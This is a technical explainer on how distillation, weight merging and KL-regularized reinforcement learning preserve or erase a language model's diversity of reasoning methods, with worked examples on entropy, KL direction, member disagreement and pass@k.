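# Whether a model's internal diversity of reasoning survives distillation, merging and further training

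## What internal diversity is and how it is measured

Internal diversity is the presence, within one AI system, of several distinct ways of getting from a question to an answer. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities. Its policy is the rule that maps an input to a probability distribution over outputs. Depending on its policy, a model given the same mathematics problem a hundred times may produce a hundred near-copies of one solution, or a mixture of algebra, geometry and brute-force enumeration.

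Developers deliberately build in such variety because models that reason differently tend to make different mistakes, and voting or comparing their answers can catch some of them. However, fifty networks need about fifty times the memory and computation of one, and a debate among models multiplies the text they have to generate. Developers therefore often compress the system into a single model, average its weights, or train it further for another purpose. The original differences may survive that step, or one policy may come to dominate. The result depends on both the step and the definition of a difference, which varies considerably among researchers.

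### Designs that hold several ways of reasoning

The simplest design is the ensemble, in which a developer trains several models, called members, separately and combines their outputs, usually by averaging their probabilities. In *Hydra*, Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020) trained 50 networks to recognise handwritten digits and 50 more to classify small photographs. Members of a modern ensemble commonly share an architecture and a training procedure, so they differ only because of their random starting points and the randomness of training itself, as Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*.

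Debating models exchange text instead of averaging numbers. In the procedure from *ARLArena* (2026), an odd number of models first answer the question independently. If more than half agree, their answer stands. If not, each model answers the question again, given the candidate answers and reasoning from the previous round, for up to a fixed number of rounds. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* adds a training stage that uses reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of rewarded outputs, to help the models make better use of such debates.

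A mixture of experts is a single network in which some layers replace the usual large block with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 384 routed experts in each such layer. It uses six of them for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token, and so activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time. The design does not require an expert to correspond to a subject or a style of reasoning. In the model's first three layers, a fixed hash of the token's identity determines the experts, so the choice there does not depend on the line of argument.

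The remaining design trains one model on several objectives at once. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, give a language model a shared body and a separate output layer, or head, for each objective, such as accuracy or engagement. All the heads start from the same weights with small random changes, and each trains on its own data. When the model answers, a user can pick one head or blend several with chosen weights.

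Variety can also appear without any of these designs. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to mark where several models' written reasoning on 8,262 problems raised questions, changed perspective or set two views against each other. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about 21 percentage points more likely to shift perspective than DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built on the same base, after adjustment for text length. This approach counts the viewpoints expressed in the text, but two viewpoints may concern the same method of solving a problem.

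### Operations that can remove them

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs, or the output probabilities, of one or more teachers. When the teachers form an ensemble, the simplest method trains the student to match their average prediction. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and a teacher scores each token. DeepSeek used this method to combine separately trained models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following into one. *DeepSeek-V4* calls those models experts, a word also used for the sub-networks behind a router. "Specialists" is a clearer name for them because each is a whole model.

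Weight merging combines models by averaging or adding their parameters, without further training. It does not necessarily reduce variety. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) merges versions of a model from before and after alignment (training towards human preferences) to choose a balance between the variety of the first and the quality of the second. Weight merging and distillation from several teachers are both forms of consolidation, which turns several models or modes into one. Further training, the broadest of the three operations, covers anything that continues to change the weights, whether by imitating worked solutions, by following human preferences or by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

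### Five things that can survive or vanish

Suppose one model solves school mathematics problems by algebra, another by drawing figures and a third by writing a short program, and a developer distils all three into one student model. Asking whether their diversity survived then means asking five separate questions.

The student may reproduce the average answer, giving each possible answer the mean of the teachers' probabilities. It may or may not keep the spread of answers, which includes how widely the probability is scattered and how much of that scatter comes from disagreement between teachers. Separately, it may or may not keep the teachers' strengths in particular domains. If the figure-drawing teacher was the best of the three at geometry, the student may keep that advantage or be middling in every domain. The recovery rate is the share of the specialists' average gain over their starting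 model that the consolidated model keeps. Because it is an average, it can hide differences between domains. A rate of 80% may mean that the model kept four fifths of the gain in each of five domains, or all of the gain in four and none in the fifth.

Internal diversity could also mean having distinct routes to the same answer. All three teachers may agree that the answer is 12, and a student that only ever uses algebra will also write 12, so the loss of the other methods won't show up in any measure based on final answers. The last possible meaning is a set of separable internal representations, which are patterns of activity inside the student that correspond to the three methods and that a researcher could find and switch on or off one at a time.

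Models that behave identically can have different internal representations, so representations need to be considered separately from behaviour. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that this can happen in a small case, a network with two linear layers whose output is W₂W₁x for an input x. Multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix Q and the second layer's by its inverse changes the activity between the layers but leaves the output the same for every input. Some weights even make this hidden activity trace the outline of an elephant while the network still solves its task. Hidden activity reflects the task only in certain solutions, including those that tolerate noise in the weights. The proofs concern linear networks, though simulations with nonlinear ones gave consistent results.

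Braun and colleagues also found that networks with similar representations can behave differently, because the second layer can use the same activity in different ways. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats similar representations as a guarantee of similar function. The two results don't conflict, because that paper considers what could be decoded from a representation, while Braun and colleagues consider what the network actually does with it. Both agree on the point that matters for distillation, which is that a student can match its teachers' answers on a task and still differ from them internally.

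Even among measures of output, one can fall while another barely changes. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B on news summaries. A version trained by imitation scored 0.46 for semantic diversity, and one trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, scored 0.21. Their scores for logical diversity were nearly the same, at 1.08 and 1.07. Researchers often use "diversity collapse" for a drop in any such measure, so readers have to check which one fell.

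### Entropy, KL divergence and member disagreement

Entropy measures the spread of a single distribution p over possible outputs y:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A model that is certain of its answer has an entropy of zero, and one that splits its probability evenly between two answers has an entropy of one bit. Entropy measures how spread out the probability is, but not where the spread comes from. When researchers compute it over tokens, an even choice between "so" and "therefore" contributes as much entropy as an even choice between algebra and geometry.

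The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence between two distributions, P and Q, is zero only when they are identical, and it generally changes when they are swapped. Forward KL takes the teacher as P and the student as Q, and penalizes the student for giving low probability to outputs the teacher makes likely. Reverse KL takes the student as P, and penalizes it for giving high probability to outputs the teacher makes unlikely. Both depend on the reference distribution, so if that is the average of an ensemble, a student can reach zero without retaining any information about which members disagreed with each other.

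Member disagreement fills that gap. For M members with predictions p₁ to p_M and average p̄, it is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

Tran and colleagues call this quantity model uncertainty. It is also the Jensen-Shannon divergence that Abe and colleagues use, and it equals the average KL divergence from the members to their mean.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and three members give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.633, which has an entropy of 0.948 bits. Each member's own entropy is 0.469 bits, because probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same entropy when there are two answers. The disagreement is the difference between these two entropies, about 0.48 bits. If all three members instead give A a probability of 0.633, the mean and its entropy are unchanged, but each member's own entropy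 is also 0.948 bits, so the disagreement is zero.

In the first trio, two members are confident of A and one is confident of B, while in the second all three are unsure. A student that has learned the average gives A a probability of 0.633 in both cases, so nobody can tell from its output which trio taught it. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to call in a human.

Measuring member disagreement requires members to compare, so it is undefined for a single network unless that network keeps separate heads, as the student in *Hydra* does. It also depends on what the members predict. If they predict final answers, three members that reach 12 by three different routes show no disagreement.

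### Coverage, and the lucky guess

Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, its coverage on that problem is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Since nobody knows pᵢ, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones and use the estimate

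pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer among ten, pass@5 comes to 50%.

Two hypothetical models attempt the same 100 problems. One solves each problem with probability 0.3, while the other always solves 60 of them and never solves the remaining 40.

| | Solves each problem 30% of the time | Always solves 60, never the other 40 |
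|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 60% |
| pass@3 | 65.7% | 60% |
| pass@16 | 99.7% | 60% |

The second model is the better choice for a user who asks once, but the first is better if the user can draw sixteen answers and check them. These figures do not show that the first model is more diverse, because it may use only one method for each problem and make a mistake carrying it out seven times out of ten. *LUMOS* (2026) points out more generally that pass@k does not measure the variety among correct solutions or how probability is spread over the responses.

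Large values of k cause another problem, because even a tiny chance of success on each attempt grows towards certainty as k increases. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a pass@16 of 99%. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) report that a model with no special training on the task reached 100%, given 8,192 attempts, on a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. They propose a complementary measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. At τ = 0.2, the first model in the table scores 100% and the second 60%. At τ = 0.8, the first falls to zero and the second stays at 60%.

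Other papers restrict the test. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out pure multiple-choice benchmarks when it studies pass@k, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 to keep repeated guessing from dominating the result. That limit can still be too high, because random guessing among 30 equally likely answers reaches 66% at k = 32.

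Coverage can also understate a model's internal diversity. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found that pass@k fell in two small models late in fine-tuning on school arithmetic, while pass@1 kept rising. When they sampled each solution's first token uniformly from the eight most likely, much of the coverage returned without retraining. A low pass@k can therefore mean that a model rarely uses a line of reasoning it can still produce.

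### Different wording and different reasoning

Counting routes requires deciding when two solutions differ. Automatic measures usually compare word sequences or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared such measures with human judgments. Their 17 annotators judged 80 pairs of correct solutions, counting a pair as different if the solutions used different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or took different points of view, such as coordinates versus classical geometry. The automatic measures erred in both directions. Local changes, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to make two solutions with the same approach score as more different than two solutions with different approaches.

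They therefore had a language model sort correct solutions into groups by approach. It matched the human labels 85% of the time, which is decent given that the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. Their disagreement also shows that the line between one approach and another is not always clear. They then examined Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its pass@32, a measure of coverage, rose from 60.3% to 64.4% on a set of olympiad problems. On another set of problems, the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. This second figure covers only problems that every version of the model could solve at least 16 times. Although the two figures come from different problems, they suggest that coverage is a poor stand-in for variety of method.

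Papers also differ in how they define a distinct route. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) requires a different key idea and does not count changes in algebraic manipulation or in the order of computation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a looser rule, instructing its judge to count two responses with the same general approach as different if crucial intermediate steps differ. Strategy counts made under these two rules are not comparable.

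### Why accuracy is not enough, and when a loss does no harm

Accuracy reduces all of this to one number, so systems that differ greatly in other respects can have the same accuracy. Both trios in the earlier example choose A every time, so they score alike on any set of such questions. In *Hydra*, an ensemble of 50 digit classifiers was right on 98.51% of test images and an ordinary distilled student on 98.43%, but Tran and colleagues could not report a disagreement figure for the student because it was a single network.

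The opposite mistake is to treat every fall in diversity as damage. Suppose that, of the earlier members with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for A, the third moves to 0.9. Disagreement drops from 0.48 bits to zero whichever answer is right. If A is right, the average probability of the right answer rises from 0.633 to 0.9, and nothing of value is lost. If B is right, that average falls from 0.367 to 0.1, and the group loses the only member that favoured the right answer.

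How often the benign case occurs seems to depend on how strong the ensemble's members are. Abe and colleagues trained nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers, encouraging the members' predictions either to differ or to agree. Encouraging disagreement helped small networks, as older theory would predict, but harmed large ones. Encouraging agreement among large networks was often harmless and sometimes useful. They argue that large networks are correct and confident on most inputs, so a member can differ from the rest on those inputs only by making a worse prediction. This argument holds for labels, where only one output is correct, but it is much weaker for reasoning routes, since the same theorem can have a valid proof by geometry and another by algebra.

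Open-ended tasks call for a measure that does not count errors as diversity. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs for 108 loosely specified tasks. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without an error, and two programs as the same if they returned the same outputs. One version of their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the total number sampled. By the usual embedding distance, a base model looked the most varied in its family, although very few of its programs ran. Preference-tuned models often looked less varied by such measures but had higher effective diversity, because many more of their programs worked. Among valid programs alone, the tuned models were less varied, so they had lost some valid variety as well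 as errors.

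## What the mathematics predicts

For each of these operations, the training objective determines the distribution an ideal model learns, and a short calculation can often find that distribution before any experiment. An ideal model can represent any probability distribution and trains until its loss stops falling. Real models do neither perfectly, so the calculations give only a baseline. Some of the more useful results describe what happens in distillation when the student model is too small to reach that baseline.

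### Two ways to average several teachers

Suppose K teachers assign distributions q₁ to q_K to the possible answers to one prompt, and a single student p trains to match all of them. Each teacher has a weight wₖ, and the weights add up to one. With forward KL, the total loss splits into two parts:

Σ wₖ KL(qₖ‖p) = D + KL(q̄‖p), where q̄ = Σ wₖ qₖ

Here D is the teachers' disagreement, a weighted version of the member disagreement defined earlier. D doesn't depend on the student, so training can only shrink the other term, which reaches zero when the student equals q̄, the arithmetic mean of the teachers. The training loss therefore can't fall below D. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) states this identity for general probability distributions and gives an upper limit for D, which is one bit for two equally weighted teachers.

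Reverse KL leads to a different average:

Σ wₖ KL(p‖qₖ) = KL(p‖g) − log Z, where g(y) = q₁(y)^w₁ · … · q_K(y)^w_K / Z

The best student is now g, the teachers' geometric mean, with Z chosen to make its probabilities add up to one. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for on-policy distillation from several specialists. This holds because reverse KL depends on each teacher only through the logarithms of its probabilities, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

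The two averages can differ a great deal. In this example, two equally weighted teachers strongly prefer different answers and agree about a third:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Arithmetic mean (forward KL) | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.29 |
| Normalized geometric mean (reverse KL) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

In the last row, two answers have teacher probabilities of 0.70 and 0.01, whose geometric mean is about 0.084. Both teachers give the third answer 0.29, so its mean is also 0.29. Dividing each mean by the total for the three answers, 0.457, gives the probabilities shown. The third answer is now the student's most probable, though it was the most probable answer for neither teacher.

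Compromising gives the student a lower average reverse KL than copying Teacher 1, although textbooks often describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning that it settles on one peak of its target. A copy of Teacher 1 has a divergence of zero from Teacher 1 and 4.23 bits from Teacher 2, an average of 2.11, while the compromise averages 1.13. Either teacher can in effect make an answer rare by giving it a low probability. That may be useful if Answer 3 is a cautious reply that both teachers might give. But if the three answers stand for three methods of solving a problem, the student uses each teacher's most likely method 18% of the time, about half as often as the arithmetic mean would.

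Both averages are much older than language models. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) notes that statisticians call them the linear and logarithmic opinion pools. Their link to the two KL directions is easy to misread because papers name the directions differently. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves the same two results but uses "forward" for what most distillation researchers call "reverse". Checking which distribution comes first in the formula is safer than relying on the name.

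### When the teachers do not conflict

These compromises arise only when several teachers score responses to the same prompt. In the usual form of multi-teacher on-policy distillation, each prompt x has a label d(x) that assigns it to one specialist, and the loss on that prompt is KL(p‖q_d(x)). A student can reduce every loss term to zero by matching the mathematics specialist on mathematics prompts and the coding specialist on coding prompts. It doesn't have to average the teachers, so the direction of the KL divergence doesn't affect the ideal result.

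Sun and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 24.89 on average across mathematics, code and instruction following. Its three specialists, each used only in its own domain, averaged 30.52. The student recovered 54% of that gain when all three specialists graded every prompt with equal weight, and 94% when labels were used to send each prompt to one specialist.

The guarantee has two limits. First, a single prompt may ask for a derivation, a program that checks it and an answer in a fixed data format, so no one specialist is the right teacher for the whole response. Letting several specialists grade it results in a geometric mean again, although weights that vary from token to token, as Sun and colleagues propose, can keep that mean close to the most relevant specialist. Second, all domains share the student's parameters, so an update that helps with code may damage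 mathematics even when the ideal solutions are compatible.

Separate output heads, as in the *Hydra* method from Tran and colleagues, also avoid the averaging. Each head has a separate loss that compares it with one ensemble member, and all the losses can reach zero together.

### How one student can hold every member

A language model produces long texts, and this allows a single student with a single output to hold several members without blending them. Imagine picking one member at random, with probabilities wₘ, and letting it write the entire text. The resulting distribution over whole texts is a mixture:

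P(y) = Σ wₘ Pₘ(y)

Any distribution over texts breaks down into a sequence of next-token probabilities, so a large enough language model can reproduce this one exactly. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, write out what those probabilities are. At each position they are a weighted average of the members' next-token probabilities, and each member's weight is

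wₘ(text so far) = wₘ Pₘ(text so far) / Σⱼ wⱼ Pⱼ(text so far)

This is Bayes' rule applied to which member is generating the text. The more likely a member was to have produced the text so far, the more weight its prediction of the next token gets.

The weights can shift almost entirely to one member within a few steps. In a simple example, two members, equally likely to be chosen, write ten-step solutions in which each step is either algebra (A) or geometry (G). One member writes A with probability 0.9 at every step, and the other with probability 0.1. A student that has learned the mixture is equally likely to start with A or G. Once it has written an A, the algebra member's weight rises to 0.9, and the chance of another A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two As the weight is 0.988, and after three it is 0.999. From then on the student behaves almost exactly like the algebra member,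 although in another sample it might have ended up behaving like the geometry member.

If the members' probabilities are instead averaged at every token, the probability of A in the same example stays at 0.5, whatever the text so far. A solution of ten algebra steps comes up 17% of the time under the mixture and 0.1% of the time under token-by-token averaging. In *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that sampling from the averaged probabilities is equivalent to picking a new member at random for every token. The members therefore take turns within each text. Fu, Jiang and colleagues use this equivalence to speed up ensembles by a factor of 1.78 to 2.68, since only one model has to run at a time.

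Training with reverse KL does not preserve the individual members either. If training minimizes the student's reverse KL to both members above, measured over whole texts, the best student follows the geometric mean of their distributions, which gives all 1,024 possible ten-step solutions the same probability.

The training data and targets determine whether a student learns the mixture or the relay. If each training text comes entirely from one member, and the student learns to predict those texts, the mixture minimizes the student's loss. If the student instead matches the members' averaged probabilities at every position, it learns the relay. A developer could get either result with the same teachers and forward KL.

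Malinin and Gales compared the two ways of combining members, using ensembles of ten translation models and six speech-recognition models. Token-by-token averaging did slightly better. It scored 30.1 against 29.9 on a measure of English-to-German translation quality, and got 4.2% of words wrong against 4.5% on clear speech. They suspect that their search procedure suits token-by-token averaging because it builds text one token at a time. The members also differed only in their random starting points, so there were probably few distinct methods for the mixture to keep separate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about members that solve problems by different methods.

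Even in theory, the mixture cannot help with a one-token answer, because there is no earlier text to show which member is generating it, and the mixture reduces to the arithmetic mean of its members' predictions. The same is true of any image classifier. In longer texts, an opening that only the geometry member would produce makes the mixture continue as that member would. That would fit the result from Nguyen and colleagues, who recovered much of a model's lost coverage by varying only the first token.

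### What happens to entropy when the student falls short

A student that is too small to match its teacher has to make errors, and the direction of the KL divergence influences which ones. Suppose the teacher writes two-step solutions, AA half the time and GG the other half, and the student's second step cannot depend on its first. With forward KL over whole solutions, the best student spreads its probability evenly over AA, AG, GA and GG. It keeps both methods, but half of its solutions mix them, which the teacher never does. With reverse KL, any probability on AG or GA makes the loss infinite, so the best student always writes AA or always writes GG. Its solutions are all valid, but it uses only one of the teacher's two methods.

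The teacher's entropy in this example is one bit. The forward-KL student has two bits and the reverse-KL student has none. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, show that the increase under forward KL follows an exact rule:

average entropy of student = average entropy of teacher + average KL(teacher‖student)

In the example, the student's entropy of two bits equals the teacher's one bit plus the remaining divergence of one bit. The proof multiplies all the student's logits, its scores for the next token, by a common factor, which makes the student more or less confident everywhere. Where training has settled, a tiny change in this factor does not change the loss to first order, so the student's average logit is the same whether the student or the teacher picks the tokens. The student's entropy minus the teacher's equals the KL divergence minus the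 gap between those two averages. Since that gap is zero, the entropies differ by exactly the divergence.

The rule assumes that training can rescale the model's final layer, as it can in standard language models, and that the student has reached a stationary point of the forward-KL loss. It applies to the average over the contexts in the training data. On a single prompt, the student's entropy may be higher or lower than the teacher's, unless the network can adjust its confidence separately in every context. Ordinary training on text is a special case in which the teacher is whatever process wrote the text. The rule then implies that a converged model's average entropy equals its training loss, and measurements on released language models agree closely with this.

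When the teacher is the arithmetic mean of an ensemble, the rule implies that the student's average entropy is the sum of the members' own entropy, their disagreement, and the remaining divergence between student and teacher. A student can therefore have higher entropy than the ensemble because it learned badly, so high entropy alone doesn't show that diversity survived.

Reverse KL has no equivalent rule. Its loss is

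KL(p‖q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y) − H(p)

The term with log q pushes the student away from tokens the teacher gives low probability, and the entropy term pushes it to spread out. When the teacher gives some tokens much higher probability than others, the first term usually dominates and the student's entropy falls. When the teacher's probabilities are nearly equal, log q is almost flat, so the entropy term dominates and the student ends up more spread out than its teacher. Training on conflicting teachers has a similar effect. In the earlier example with three answers, each teacher has an entropy of 0.94 bits, and the reverse-KL student has 1.31 bits.

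Zucchet and Linderman explore the boundary with a toy language model. Each context is a fixed random list of 128 numbers, and one shared matrix turns that list into probabilities for 64 possible tokens. Adding contexts makes the task harder because they all share the matrix. With few contexts, the student matches the teacher and both divergences give the same entropy. As the number of contexts grows, forward KL always raises entropy above the teacher's, while reverse KL at first lowers it. With too many contexts, or too diffuse a teacher, reverse KL raises it as well. For nearly uniform teachers, they derive that either divergence raises entropy by a fraction 1 − h/n of the distance between the teacher's entropy and the maximum possible, where n is the number of contexts and h is the length of each list. For 2,048 contexts that fraction is 94%, so the student has learned very little. In their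 runs with real language models, reverse KL always lowered entropy on average.

The choice of divergence makes little difference when the student can match the teacher and starts close to it. Both losses then have the same optimum, and their gradients agree to first order, so training follows nearly the same path. This requires the student's probability for every token to be close to the teacher's in relative terms. A small average KL divergence does not guarantee that, because it gives little weight to tokens that are rare under both models, and a rarely used method may well begin with such a token.

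In practice, on-policy distillation usually departs slightly from reverse KL over whole solutions, the objective for which the student that always writes AA is optimal. Most implementations treat the text the student has just written as fixed when they compute an update, so they ignore how an early token changes the rest of the text.

### Why nearby models merge into their average

Weight merging involves no loss function, but a Taylor expansion shows what it does to nearby models. Write each model's weights as θₘ = θ̄ + δₘ, where θ̄ is the average of all the models' weights. The deviations δₘ then add up to zero. For any smooth output f, such as the logit of one token, the average output is

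(1/M) Σ f(θₘ) = f(θ̄) + (1/2M) Σ δₘᵀ f″(θ̄) δₘ + smaller terms

The first-order terms cancel because the deviations sum to zero. The merged model f(θ̄) therefore computes roughly the average of the original models' outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between their weights. For a model with a single weight w and output w², merging weights of 1.0 and 1.2 gives an output of 1.21, and the average of the two original outputs is 1.22. Merging weights of −1 and 1 gives an output of 0, although both original models output 1.

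Distance here means distance between weights, and models that behave alike can be far apart. A two-layer network with output w₂w₁x computes the same function whether both weights are 1 or both are −1, but averaging the weights of those two networks gives one that outputs zero for every input. Braun and colleagues studied this freedom to rearrange hidden activity. Developers usually merge models that started from the same checkpoint, which makes such mismatches less likely.

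For language models, the natural f is the logarithm of a probability. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, consider specialists that share a starting model and define rₖ as the logarithm of specialist k's probability for a token divided by the starting model's. To first order, if a developer adds the specialists' weight changes to the starting model with coefficients αₖ, the merged model's log-ratio is

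log [π_merged / π_start] ≈ Σ αₖ rₖ

If the coefficients add up to one, this is the same geometric mean that summed reverse KL gives. For models this close together, it differs from the arithmetic mean only at second order.

Liu and colleagues connect merging to distillation. They assume that the specialists lie in one basin, a connected region of weights in which the relevant KL divergences vary smoothly. To second order, the loss in multi-teacher on-policy distillation is then a quadratic function of the student's weights, and a known merging method, the Fisher merge, minimizes it. The Fisher merge averages the specialists' weights, but gives each specialist more influence over the weights its outputs depend on most. In one dimension, if specialist A's outputs are nine times as sensitive to a weight as specialist B's, measured by Fisher information, the merged value lies nine tenths of the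 way from B's value to A's. Within a basin, merging therefore approximates distillation and should lose roughly the same things. In their experiments, a merge without further training matched or beat distilled students.

Merging specialists by adding their updates can work much better than averaging them when the updates affect separate inputs. Suppose a mathematics specialist's update raises the odds of a correct answer on a mathematics prompt from 1:1 to 8:1, and the updates for code and instruction following have no effect on that prompt. Averaging the three models takes the cube root of the eightfold change, so the odds rise only to 2:1. Adding all three updates in full gives 8:1, and the same holds in the other two domains. The merged model then retains each specialist in full, and the input determines which one it behaves like.

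Real updates do not separate that cleanly. Sun and colleagues measured how far each specialist's next-token preferences had shifted from the starting model's. On mathematics prompts, the average shift was 6.33 for the code specialist and 4.08 for the mathematics specialist. A large shift is not necessarily harmful, and no specialist scored more than 1.3 points below the starting model outside its own domain. But adding the updates in full would considerably change the mathematics specialist's behaviour.

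### Where reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads

In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The quantity to maximize is

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where R(y) is the reward for output y, the average runs over outputs from the policy π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define a new distribution by tilting the reference towards high rewards:

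π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

with Z again making the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for R(y) and substituting into J makes the reference policy cancel, which leaves

J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z

Z does not depend on π, so π* is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short version of this proof, and *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to whole chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning of this kind is therefore distillation by reverse KL from the teacher π*, which is defined only by a formula.

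The formula makes it easy to compare any two outputs a and b, because Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp[(R(a) − R(b))/β]

A small difference in reward can greatly change the odds between two methods. If they start with equal odds and one receives a reward 0.05 higher, the final odds in its favor are e⁵, or about 148 to 1, at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001 they are about 5 × 10²¹ to 1. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay the same, whatever the value of β.

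*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, regardless of the algorithm. With weak penalties and equal rewards for correct answers, both common settings, the target distribution tends to have a single dominant peak, and any optimizer that works properly will converge on it.

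This is convincing when rewards are unequal. When they are equal, the objective preserves an existing imbalance rather than creating one. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 45% of the time and by geometry 5% of the time, and is wrong the other 50%. Training with a reward of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, at β = 0.1, leads to about 90% algebra and 10% geometry. The odds between the methods are still 9 to 1, but the chance that sixteen samples include a geometric solution has risen from 56% to 81%. If β is 0.01 and geometric solutions earn 0.05 less, perhaps because they are longer and the reward penalizes length, the odds against them become more than 1,300 to 1.

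When correct solutions all earn equal reward, the mix of methods among them is the same at the optimum as before training. But in the model that Lee and colleagues examined, correct solutions used fewer distinct approaches after training, so something other than this optimum must account for the drop. It could be a missing KL penalty, slightly unequal rewards, or chance early in training, when one method happens to appear in more of the sampled solutions and so gets more reinforcement.

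Without a KL penalty, every policy that produces only top-scoring answers is optimal, even one that uses a single method, so the objective does nothing to preserve the other methods. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximizing average reward itself and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

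*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but it counts a method as collapsed only if its probability is exactly zero. The proof starts from the same formula and observes that π* gives some probability to every output that the reference policy can produce. That holds even at odds of 5 × 10²¹ to 1. The proof is therefore compatible with the earlier paper, which uses "collapse" to mean that a method is too unlikely for anyone to see it in practice.

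Replacing the penalty with forward KL weakens the optimum's preference for higher-reward outputs but doesn't remove it, despite forward KL's reputation for covering all of a target's peaks. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the new optimum as βπ_ref(y)/(c − R(y)), where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For two outputs with equal starting odds, a reward gap of 0.05 and β = 0.01, the optimum favors the higher-reward output by about 10 to 1, compared with 148 to 1 under the original penalty. Equal rewards again leave the odds unchanged.

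Changing the reward is more effective. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a reward proportional to log(target/π_ref) makes the optimum equal to any chosen target, including one with two separate peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues similarly raise the reward for good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. In the example with odds of 9 to 1, a bonus of β log 9 (only 0.022 at β = 0.01) would make algebra and geometry equally common. The method requires knowing which answers are good, and the bonus must grow with β.

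The same formula covers models trained on several objectives. Suppose each specialist is the optimum for its own reward Rₖ, with the same reference policy and β. The optimum for the averaged reward Σ wₖRₖ is then proportional to π_ref exp(Σ wₖRₖ/β), which is the normalized geometric mean of the specialists. Training one model on averaged rewards and distilling the specialists with summed reverse KL both target this optimum exactly. Merging nearby specialists with coefficients that add up to one targets it approximately.

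### Predictions that experiments can test

These results lead to several predictions, each of which could turn out to be wrong for real models:

- A classifier distilled from an averaged ensemble should come close to the ensemble's accuracy but give no reliable way to tell disagreement from shared uncertainty. Separate heads should restore that information.
- A student trained on whole solutions from several teachers should usually finish a solution in the method it began with, and should use each method about as often as the training data did. A student trained on probabilities averaged at every token should switch methods more often partway through.
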